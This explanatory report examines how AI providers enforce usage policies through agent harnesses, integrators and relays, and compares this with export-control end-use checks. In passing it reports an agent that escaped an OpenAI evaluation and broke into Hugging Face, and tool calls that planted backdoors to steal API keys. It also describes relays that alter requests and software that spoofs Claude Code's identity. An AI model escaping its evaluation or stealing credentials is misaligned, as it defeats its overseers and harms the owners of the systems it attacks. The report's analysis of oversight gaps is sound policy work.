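# Can AI model providers enforce end-use restrictions when third-party agent harnesses sit in between?

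## How a request travels from user to model, and what the provider can see

Model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run proprietary AI models on servers they own or rent, and sell access to those models. Each provider publishes a usage policy that lists the uses it forbids or allows only on conditions. Some of these rules are end-use restrictions, which limit the purposes a model may be used for. A customer may look for weaknesses in a network to repair them, for example, but not to break in. To enforce an end-use restriction, a provider has to know something about what its customers are doing and why. Much of the traffic now arrives through software and services that other people run.

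Programs reach a model through its API (application programming interface), a published format for sending text to the provider's servers and getting text back. A plain chatbot needs one request for each answer, but an agent harness does more. Anthropic defines a harness as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, by processing inputs, orchestrating tool calls and returning results. Providers make some harnesses themselves, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent built on its Claude models. Others are open, so anyone may run and change the code. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts even a script of a few dozen lines as an agent if it reaches a model, runs in a loop, and has tools that act on its surroundings.

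### A network audit, call by call

Suppose a user installs an open harness on a laptop, gives it a range of network addresses and types an instruction to audit the company's network. The harness assembles a first request containing a system prompt (standing instructions, usually from the harness's developer), the user's instruction, and a list of tools, each with a description and the required format for its inputs. One of the tools runs commands on the laptop.

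The model cannot run anything itself. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, it returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Here, that might be a command to scan the address range for open ports. The harness runs the scan from the laptop, then sends a new request containing the earlier messages, the model's reply and the scan's output. The model might next return a command to check whether a web server runs outdated software, and the cycle repeats until it returns a written report instead of a tool call. Even a modest audit can take dozens of rounds, each a separate request to the provider.

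Each request repeats the ones before it, so the last could show the provider nearly the whole audit if the harness keeps the work in a single conversation. But a harness may instead start a new conversation for each machine it examines, or drop old steps to save money, and then the provider receives fragments. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions, though it can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product.

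### What reaches the provider and what does not

Every request carries a credential, usually an API key, which is a secret string that ties the request to an account. The provider has contact and payment details for that account and sees the network address the request came from. It also receives the content of the request. In the audit, this includes the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's instruction and the results of every scan, such as open ports, software versions and possibly a password the harness found in a configuration file. Someone at the provider who read all this would have a detailed picture of the work.

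However, Anthropic notes that the model receives a tool's description and result but never the code behind it, so a tool labelled as a laboratory simulator could be acting on a live network. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit. In its model, the provider logs the input, output, time, session and account for each call, but does not observe the agent's outside actions, the machine it runs on, or any rewriting of the text before it was sent. Tools that run on the provider's own servers are an exception. Anthropic executes web searches and some code itself, so it sees those actions as well as their reported results. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run.

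Whether the audit is legitimate depends on who owns the network, whether the owner agreed, and what the user does with the findings. The provider can't establish any of these from the traffic. A consultant and an intruder may issue identical commands for hours and differ only in where they send the findings. The user can claim to have the owner's permission or attach a signed letter, but an intruder can do the same.

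Anthropic met this problem in its own data. It had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from the public API, and one of the riskiest groups was described as planting backdoors to steal API keys, disguised as ordinary development work. Anthropic believes that many such apparent thefts were security evaluations. It also could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Privacy constraints kept its staff from reading the underlying records. Reading them might have settled some cases, but not whether the trades went through, because those would have been carried out on someone else's system.

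Checking the customer beforehand fills only part of the gap. OpenAI runs a reviewed programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for people who do security work with its models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval applies to a person or service, an organisation and project, a model and a product. It does not set the scope of the engagement, and OpenAI tells developers to review each proposed tool call against the approved scope themselves. If the auditor is an approved consultant, OpenAI knows who is asking, but the consultant has to check whether tonight's target is on the client's list.

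The network's owner, by contrast, can see the scans arriving but not which provider or account is behind them. Chocron and colleagues cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. OpenAI, which was running the agent itself, separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

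### Four ways to reach the same model

The text of the audit could be identical on every route, but how much the provider knows about the person at the laptop depends on the route. Canale and Soulis point out that most agents let the user switch routes by changing a single setting.

| Arrangement | Account the provider sees | What it learns about the person running the audit |
|---|---|---|
| User's own API key | The user's or the employer's | Contact and payment details, network address |
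| Subscription login inside outside software | The user's personal plan | Much the same, but the software may pose as the provider's own |
| Integrator's product | The integrator's | Nothing direct, unless the integrator attaches a code for each user |
| Intermediary pooling many users | The intermediary's | At most a code or a scrambled identity |

A direct key identifies an account holder, which may be a company with thousands of staff. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a corporate gateway that holds the provider's credential, never shares it with employees, and records which employee made each request. If company policy requires it, the gateway also removes or masks personal and payment data before a prompt leaves the company. If an employee ran the audit through such a system, the provider could identify only the employer, which would have its own record of who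 made the request.

A subscription is a flat-rate plan meant for the provider's own applications. When the user logs in, the application receives a token tied to the account. Claude Code accepts either such a token or an API key, according to Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment information and device details among the data it may collect. The provider can therefore know quite a lot about the user, but it may not know which software they are using. In January 2026 VentureBeat reported that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had been sending headers that made its traffic look like Claude Code's. Anthropic's fuller view of Claude Code sessions is less useful if the traffic comes from a different program.

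An integrator builds the model into its own product and sells it to others, as Cursor does with its code editor. The provider's customer is the integrator, and the provider depends on it to pass on the usage rules by contract. The provider may also receive a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes one end user from another without naming anybody. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends using these identifiers.

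Intermediaries sell or forward access to many users, often to many models at once. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, when a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a hashed one that doesn't reveal the user's name. If one of its customers serves many people and attaches no identifiers, they all share that customer's identity. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, forwards an opaque code for each end user when the developer sets one. By default, OpenRouter keeps data about each request, such as its length, but not the prompts. The exceptions are suspected child abuse material and some models that come with retention for abuse prevention. This complicates the audit because the provider may have the transcript but doesn't deal with the customer, and the intermediary, which does, usually has no transcript.

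The model provider may also not see the transcript when a cloud company resells its model. In *Data retention*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a default mode in which it may keep requests to prevent abuse but does not share them with the model provider. The details depend on the model.

A provider can at least negotiate with the companies that run these documented channels. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for undocumented ones by searching the code behind academic papers. They found 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access on the seller's own credentials and bypass the provider's regional limits. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of them. The search could only find services that researchers use, so we can infer little from it about the size of the market.

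An intermediary can also change what passes through it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that, although each connection is encrypted, a relay decrypts the request before forwarding it and can alter the instructions, the choice of model or the reply. Of the 20 relays Wu and colleagues tested, four returned tool calls that the request had explicitly disabled, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official API did for identical requests. They could not tell whether these five relays had added text or changed the token count. If the relays added text, the provider received instructions that the user never wrote.

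### Who, what and what for

The three kinds of restriction on a model require different evidence. Some restrictions concern who may use it. OpenAI, for example, does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and it can check a user's account, payment card or network address if the user connects directly. Others concern what the model may produce. A provider can refuse to write working attack code for anyone, and it can apply that rule to the text whichever route the request took. End-use restrictions concern what the work is for. A user in a permitted country who asks for a routine port scan breaks neither of the first two kinds of rule, but may still be preparing to break into the network.

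Providers therefore have a reason to enforce rules about purpose by restricting who can use their models, since a user's employer is much easier to establish than the user's intention. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. VentureBeat reported that staff at xAI, a rival developer, had been using Claude through Cursor, and that in January 2026 the models stopped responding for them. An xAI co-founder told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was now enforcing this policy for all its major competitors. Such a restriction would also block an xAI engineer with a harmless task, and it might miss someone building a rival product under another name.

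### How export control handles purpose

Governments have been trying for decades to restrict what dual-use items are used for by controlling their export. These are goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military or other dangerous uses, such as precision machine tools, certain pumps and chemicals, and chip-making equipment. The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department administers. The European Union has a similar regulation.

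An exporter first checks the item against a control list. If the item is listed, the exporter may need a licence, depending on the destination. The application names the buyer, the end user (often a different company) and the declared end use, and the authorities may ask for a signed statement from the end user. They can refuse the application or approve it with conditions. They can also carry out an end-use check, either before granting the licence or after delivery. An official typically visits the site to see whether the customer is genuine, or whether the item is where it should be and being used as declared. The authorities worry about diversion, the movement of an item to another user or use. For example, a machine tool sold to a tractor factory might pass through a trading company in a third country and end up making missile parts.

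Most goods are not on any such list, but catch-all rules still cover them. An exporter needs a licence even for an ordinary pump if it knows the pump is going to a chemical weapons programme, or if the government has told it so. Under American law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which the authorities may infer from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

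Catch-all export rules are the closest parallel to a provider's end-use restrictions, since both apply to general-purpose products and depend on what the seller knows about the customer's aims. But an exporter who breaks the law faces fines or prison, while a usage policy is mostly a private contract, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access.

The larger difference is that a model provider keeps control of its product while the customer uses it. Once a machine tool ships, the exporter can't monitor each use or stop the machine, and has little further say apart from spare parts and servicing. The machine keeps working even if the buyer lied. With a served model, every round of the network audit passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can answer twenty-nine calls and refuse the thirtieth.

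However, an inspector can visit a machine and check its serial number, while the audit's list of weaknesses is text, with no site to inspect. The user can copy it, sell it, or act on it a year later on another continent. The power to refuse is therefore most useful when a harmful task needs the model at every step, and least useful when one answer is enough. Even on a long task, the provider must notice that the steps belong together. OpenAI conceded in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), an announcement about customers whose requests and answers it does not keep, that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

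A user refused by one provider can also turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. As with the machine tool, the developer cannot see or refuse any requests after release.

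## What usage policies require and whom they bind

A provider that can refuse calls partway through a task still needs a rule for which calls to refuse, and someone to hold responsible if it refuses too late. Its usage policy and the related contracts supply both. Anthropic's revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's on 20 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications, prompted partly by the longer and more independent work Claude now does. OpenAI made a larger change by requiring some intermediaries to get its approval. Both policies are good evidence of what the companies demand and from whom, but they reveal little about how anyone behaves in practice.

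### Who counts as a user

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. This includes people using its apps, developers on the API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company or authorised reseller, and end users of other companies' products that use Claude. The person auditing a network from a laptop is therefore a user, whichever of the routes described earlier they take.

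The important rule for the audit is the ban on finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation. Anthropic permits the same work on systems the user owns, with the owner's permission, or within a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws). Several other prohibitions also depend on permission that a provider can't confirm from the traffic. For instance, Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent but allows fraud screening that an account holder has agreed to.

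Anthropic also makes users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. It requires more when a model controls machinery that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output. If the connection to Anthropic drops, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. Anthropic can't check from its own servers whether these safeguards are in place, but the last one should at least let it suspend an account without leaving equipment running unsafely.

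OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contain a similar list of forbidden uses, including breaking into other people's systems. National security, intelligence and law enforcement work needs OpenAI's review and approval. OpenAI may also grant a specific partner an exception to other rules after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. It can limit the exception to that partner, that use and specific conditions. This is close to an export licence, but the policy does not provide for later visits to the partner.

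The contracts determine who is responsible for a breach. Anthropic's consumer terms hold account holders responsible for everything they submit and for the actions they direct Claude to take. Its *Commercial Terms* allow a business customer and its users to use the services only in compliance with the policy, and its *Service Specific Terms* require companies on its workplace plans to tell their staff that the policy applies. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement goes further by making the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including that of people who reach the services through the customer's own application, and by prohibiting the customer from allowing those people to break OpenAI's policies.

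OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers on Google's cloud, which required "reasonable efforts" to make end users comply (Anthropic, 2024). A customer that tried and failed could say it had met that requirement, but under OpenAI's wording it would still be responsible for what its users did.

| Position in the chain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Person running a harness on their own key | Answers for the agent's actions | Answers for all activity under the account |
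| Company whose staff use the model | Must keep users within the policy and, on workplace plans, tell them it applies | Answers for what staff do |
| Integrator | Its end users may use Claude only within the policy | Must not permit end users to break the policies, but needs no approval |
| Intermediary | Needs authorisation to resell or pass on access | Needs review and approval, then must help police users |
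| Author of an open harness who runs no service | No duty as author | No duty as author |

### From approving applications to approving intermediaries

OpenAI once ran a system much closer to licensing. According to the changelog in its policy, in early 2021 it was ruling on individual kinds of product, and did not permit generators of tweets or Instagram posts. It added detailed case-by-case requirements that March. A year later it reorganised the document around "App Review", through which developers submitted their applications for approval. In October 2022 it stopped making developers who complied with the rules wait for a decision. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it dropped the requirement to register applications and replaced it with a mixture of automated and manual monitoring.

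The changelog gives no reasons, and no figures for how many applications OpenAI reviewed or refused, so it can't show whether the reviews prevented any harm. The volume of applications may have been part of the reason, since each review takes someone's time. Application review would also work poorly for agent harnesses, because a harness's purpose depends on what the user types, so a reviewer can't judge it before launch as they could a tweet generator's.

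The approval requirement that returned in November 2026 applies to the seller of access. Anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that lets third parties directly access OpenAI's models, must first get OpenAI's review and approval. OpenAI gave model routers and AI gateways as examples, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and align their enforcement with OpenAI's.

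It is not clear how far that alignment goes. EconoTimes describes it as alignment across the intermediaries' services. A commentary on a Chinese business site, Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), takes it to mean that a user banned by one intermediary must not get access through another. If Huxiu is right, intermediaries will need a shared way to recognise people. The safety identifiers described earlier would not be enough, because each service can give the same person a different code. They do help OpenAI act against one user who misuses a shared key. Without them, Huxiu points out, OpenAI can act only against the key, which cuts off everyone else who uses it.

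Huxiu's main example is b.ai, a relay that Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, launched in May 2026. It offers blockchain logins and anonymous payment, and by early July it had more than two million users. Huxiu argues that b.ai must either change a great deal or give up OpenAI's models, because it can't hold users accountable while keeping them anonymous. That may be a little too strong, because a relay can investigate a pattern of requests and block the wallet that paid for them without knowing who owns it. But the block would not achieve much, since the owner can open another wallet in minutes.

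The rule may have little effect on the sellers OpenAI is most worried about. Huxiu describes people on Chinese second-hand marketplaces who resell capacity from pools of stolen, leaked or discounted accounts at 5 to 30 per cent of the official price. They have no reason to apply for approval and no prospect of getting it, so OpenAI still has to find them. Some established intermediaries may need to do little to comply, since OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that existing agreements continue to apply, along with any express permissions in them.

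Applications that use a model to power their own features do not need approval, though they must follow the rest of the policy. The line between these applications and intermediaries is hard to draw, because a code editor that lets users choose a model and type anything they like gives them nearly as much access as a router does. Under OpenAI's policy, a service does not need approval "solely because" it integrates a model. OpenAI could still treat such an editor as an intermediary under this wording, but the policy includes no test for when it would.

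Anthropic's usage policy has no comparable application procedure. It prohibits reselling or proxying Claude "through unauthorized means", including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which software is calling. It also prohibits giving access to anyone Anthropic has banned or anyone in a region Anthropic does not support. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the regional rule extends to companies owned or controlled by people or organisations in those regions.

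An open harness that runs on a user's own machine seems to fall outside OpenAI's approval rule, though OpenAI could read the rule differently. The rule applies to whoever operates a platform or service, and publishing code is not operating one. The user also enters their own key, so the harness's developers have not given them any access they lacked. If the same project also sold access through a hosted gateway, the gateway would need approval. Anthropic's policy also makes the person who deploys the agent responsible for it, while the developers are responsible only for their own use of Claude. A provider that objects to a harness can still block its logins without the developers' agreement, but it would not learn from the block what any user was doing.

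### Where the chain of contracts breaks

Providers rely on flow-down, in which each party passes the policy's terms to the next, to reach everyone else. Suppose a provider sells access to an integrator, which sells a security product to a consultancy, which hires a freelancer to use it. The integrator promises the provider that its customers will follow the policy. The consultancy promises the same to the integrator, and the freelancer to the consultancy. A contract generally binds only the parties to it. If the freelancer hacks a bank, the provider has a complaint against the integrator, but it usually can't sue the freelancer for breaking a promise made to somebody else, unless the freelancer also accepted the provider's own terms. Anthropic's statement that its policy applies to end users doesn't make them parties to a contract with Anthropic.

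Anthropic can refuse requests from users who have no contract with it, as it did with xAI staff who used Claude through Cursor. The lack of a contract matters more when a provider wants something from those users, such as records, an explanation or compensation.

Intermediaries can also limit what a provider sees. By default, Anthropic has no access to what customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds send to Claude or get back. Its 2024 terms for Google's cloud provided for reports on how much a customer used and required the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. More recently, Anthropic has made an exception for models it designates as "Covered Models". To use them, customers must let Anthropic keep and review inputs and outputs, even if it had promised them zero data retention. A provider can therefore use a contract to gain access to traffic it would not otherwise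 see, at least for models that customers want enough to accept the terms.

Intermediaries can also pass on outdated rules. Databricks, a data company that offers OpenAI's models on its platform, has hosted a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its own documentation. That copy predates OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries, so a customer reading it would not find the rule.

With an open harness, there may be no chain. Its developers can write and publish the code without accepting any provider's terms, although most presumably have an account for testing. They usually release it under a standard licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. The most widely used definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, excludes licences that restrict the field in which people may use a program. If a provider persuaded the developers to ban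 hacking in the licence, the harness would no longer meet that definition, and users could keep using an earlier version under the old terms. If the developers added a monitoring feature, anyone could remove it from their own copy.

Some developers of open-weight models put purpose limits in their licences. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, noted that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried the licence of Meta's Llama 2, which includes a list of prohibited uses. If copyright protects a model's files, such a licence can apply to people who never dealt with the developer, because anyone who copies the files needs permission. Lawyers have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Klyman added that no court had yet tested the restrictions in one family of these licences, and that few people were paid to enforce them. A provider that serves its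 model from its own machines gives the harness's developers nothing to copy, so it has no such licence to attach.

### Losing access

Anthropic may respond to a suspected breach with a warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination. OpenAI mentions loss of access or "other penalties" and offers an appeal. Losing access can be a severe punishment for a company that has built its product on one model, but it matters much less to someone who can open another account with a stolen card and a second email address.

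Providers used to disclose very little about how often they enforced their usage policies. Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, cites a 2023 index of ten leading developers, all of which published their permitted and prohibited uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Klyman then coded the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, and OpenAI's and Cohere's had 46 each. These counts don't measure how many breaches a developer caught. The findings are also old, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since published reports on misuse of their models.

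Klyman still saw value in unenforced rules, because most companies and users are not bad actors and many will follow a clear rule even if nobody checks. A hospital or a bank with a compliance department probably will. But an unenforced rule doesn't help against the intruder in the audit, who has already decided to break the criminal law. Klyman also saw drawbacks to strict enforcement, which can require close monitoring of users and deter independent safety researchers, whose tests often resemble misuse.

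Klyman found that the EU's AI Act at the time required providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies building on the models, but not to enforce those policies. China went further in 2023 by requiring providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use with warnings, limits or suspension.

### How export law reaches later buyers

Export authorities face the same difficulty when a buyer resells. The United States addresses it by attaching the rules to the item. If a US manufacturer sells a controlled chip to a distributor in Singapore, the chip remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations after it arrives. The distributor may need a licence from the US Commerce Department to send it on to another country, and so may the next owner. The rules also cover some foreign-made products that contain more than a set share of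 controlled American parts, generally 25 per cent but less for certain destinations. These duties apply even to companies that have no contract with the manufacturer, although a foreign company may doubt that American officials will discover a violation or be able to do much about it.

The European Union does not generally claim authority over foreign companies outside its territory, so it made its own exporters write restrictions on re-export to Russia into their contracts. Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, added in December 2023, has applied since 20 March 2024. It covers certain sensitive goods, including electronic components repeatedly found in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine. When exporters sell these goods outside the EU, except to listed partner countries such as the United States and Japan, their contracts must forbid the buyer to re-export them to Russia or for use there.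 The contracts must also contain adequate remedies for a breach, and exporters must inform their national authority once they learn of one.

This is a flow-down requirement backed by statute, and it has the same problem at the second sale. If a trader in Kazakhstan signs the clause and sells the components to a neighbour, the neighbour has made no promise to the European exporter. The European Commission tried to address this in its model clause, under which the buyer undertakes to use its best efforts to prevent resellers further down the chain from frustrating the ban, and to maintain a way of detecting those that do. Anthropic's "reasonable efforts" wording in 2024 worked in much the same way.

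Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of Article 12g on trade. That would be difficult because, in the same months, American threats of sanctions were making banks in Turkey, China and the Gulf more cautious about payments connected with Russia, and either measure could have reduced shipments. The clause's effect may be modest, since a trader who plans to supply Russia can sign it anyway, and an exporter who doesn't want to lose a customer has little incentive to look for breaches. EU legislators evidently did not think the clause was enough. In June 2024, three months after it began to apply, they also required sellers of the most sensitive components to assess and manage the risk that their goods would reach Russia. Still, the clause gives honest distributors clear notice and gives exporters grounds to end a contract without a long argument about what the parties had intended.

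Usage policies resemble the European approach, but no statute backs them. OpenAI can require a router to investigate its users, but a router that fails to do so breaches its agreement with OpenAI, often without breaking any law. Criminal law applies to the user, since breaking into a network is an offence regardless of which model the intruder used or who signed which agreement. However, prosecutors can use it only after someone has identified the intruder.

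### Claude inside the Maven system

The users in the examples so far hid their identity or purpose. The US military's use of Claude is a much easier test of the terms, because Anthropic knew who the customer was and had negotiated with it. In November 2024 Anthropic agreed to make Claude available to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. In this report's terms, Palantir was the integrator and the Defense Department was the end user. The department also signed an agreement directly with Anthropic in 2025.

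The public policy reveals little about what the two sides had agreed. In the version now in force, Anthropic forbids using its models for targeting and battlefield management, but reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Klyman warned in 2024 that such private contracts give regulators and the public a false impression of how companies use a model.

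In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that AI could combine scattered, lawfully obtainable records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it did not intend to do either, and that the law and its own policies already addressed both uses. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

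Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic asked how the military used its model. In February, Axios reported an official's complaint that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether Claude played a part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied having discussed particular operations with the department, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Whichever account is right, the official treated asking as a reason for concern, although a provider in Anthropic's position has few other ways to learn how its model was used.

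On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company had refused to relax its terms, a reversal of the usual sanction, in which the provider cuts off the customer. The Defense Department had six months to phase the products out, and Hegseth announced that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared OpenAI staff involved, so that it would rely less on the department's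 assurances.

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

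If Amodei's answer was complete, Anthropic could not have told a permitted strike from a forbidden one. It knew who the customer was and had argued over the contract line by line, but it still depended on Palantir or the department to tell it what the model had done. His answer doesn't establish that anyone broke the terms, and neither of Anthropic's two disputed limits would obviously cover a strike abroad that a human had approved, even if Claude had helped select the target. His answer also doesn't settle what everyone at Anthropic knew, since a chief executive may be unable to discuss classified work.

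## What government end-use checks find

Export authorities can send an official to check how exports are used, which Anthropic could not do in the Maven case. Two American programmes do this abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ("the Bureau" below) checks dual-use exports, and the State Department checks arms exports through its Blue Lantern programme. Together they carry out about 2,200 checks a year.

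### From shipping record to site visit

Suppose an American company sells microchips to a distributor in Turkey. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure for checking such sales. A specialist first searches shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky deals. The Bureau's policy is to refuse licences for sensitive goods going to Russia, so specialists working on Russia look mainly for goods that might get there through another country. If the Turkish sale looks suspicious, the specialist proposes a check and, once it is approved, asks the exporter for paperwork such as the invoice, the air waybill and a description of the product.

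The Bureau's guidance allows 14 days from the request for a pre-licence check (a visit before the licence decision) and 60 days from the request for a post-shipment verification (a visit after the goods have left).

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. Usually an export control officer, a Bureau official who works from an American embassy or consulate, arranges the visit with the host government. If that government won't cooperate, the visit may never happen. Because of the notice, the distributor may also know an inspector is coming. If it has already sent the chips to Russia, it will have trouble showing them to the officer, but if it plans to send them next month, it will still have them to show.

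At the site, the officer tries to account for the goods, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence such as photographs and shipping documents. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision. The table gives the results of the 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus.

| Rating | What it means | Checks | Share |
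|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The end user is complying with the licence and the regulations | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavourable | The officer found signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another violation | 38 | 5.6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | 13.9% |

A company may be rated unverified because it does not exist, refused entry, or cannot say where the item went. An unverified company could be a front for a smuggler or a badly run business that lost an email.

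After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the specialist must add the company to an internal watch list, which flags its name on later licence applications. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation. After an unverified rating, the specialist may nominate the company for the public Unverified List. Exporters must get a signed statement from a listed company before sending it any goods, even those that need no licence, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary of the rules by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

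### Commerce's checks and officers

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The 2024 total was a little over 1,440 in 60 countries, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The Bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. Only 54 of the 2025 checks came before a licence decision, so in nearly every case officials were looking for goods that had already left the country.

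The Bureau's annual report doesn't give the share of these checks that had unfavourable results. The figures for Russia and Belarus are older and cover only part of the programme, but they separate violations from visits that officers couldn't complete.

A small number of officers posted abroad do most of the checks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 11 export control officer posts abroad in October 2024. The head of the Bureau told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted to increase the number of officers from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The budget request for fiscal year 2027 counted 25 existing officers and sought more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Officers abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,600. If there were 12 to 25 officers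 that year, each averaged roughly 65 to 135 checks, while also organising events for foreign companies and dealing with host governments.

GAO found that 26 of the 36 countries it examined with a high risk of firearms diversion or misuse were outside any officer's area. The Bureau covers such places partly by sending agents from the United States for about two weeks at a time, generally between May and September. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, blamed a lack of money for the limited number of checks in countries known to pass semiconductors on to Russia.

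Sometimes the Bureau asks diplomats or trade officials to make the visit as a favour. Trade officials may have a conflict of interest, because their main job is to help American companies sell abroad. GAO found 14 firearms checks by these officials in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In 11 of them, the official who conducted or helped with the check was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers to a large American gun trade show. In two cases, the official signed up the companies as delegates while checking them. The recruiting role gave officials a reason to hope for favourable findings, though this doesn't show that the findings were wrong.

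### Blue Lantern's results

In fiscal year 2025, the US State Department began Blue Lantern end-use checks on more than 390 export authorisations or applications across 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and rated 27 per cent of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The unfavourable rate was 30 per cent in fiscal year 2022 (67 of 226 closed cases), according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report*, and more than a third in 2024.

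The most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. Officials found damaging information about the foreign company, or judged it unreliable, in 29. They couldn't confirm that a company had ordered or received the goods in 20 cases, couldn't confirm that the company existed in nine, and found no secure storage in five. These add up to 118, but only about 95 cases were unfavourable (27 per cent of 350), so some must have had more than one reason. Refusals seem to account for more than half of the unfavourable cases. State generally hadn't traced these companies' goods to a forbidden user, though many of the companies may have had something to hide.

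State rates as unfavourable many cases that Commerce would call unverified. State's 27 per cent is therefore better compared with the combined Commerce figure for Russia and Belarus, 19.5 per cent, than with the 5.6 per cent that Commerce rated unfavourable. The two programmes still cover different goods and select cases differently.

Firearms allow a closer comparison, because Commerce took over responsibility for most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from State in 2020. GAO found that 73 per cent of State's firearms checks in fiscal years 2017 to 2019 were favourable, compared with 92 per cent of Commerce's in 2021 to 2023. State's figures also included fully automatic weapons, which it continued to control. The difference seems more likely to come from the two departments choosing different cases or applying different standards than from gun buyers becoming more honest.

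Regional rates warrant even more caution. Half of the closed cases in South and Central Asia were unfavourable in 2025, up from about 17 per cent a year earlier. But State began only about 16 checks there, 4 per cent of its total, so a handful of unfavourable results could account for most of the change.

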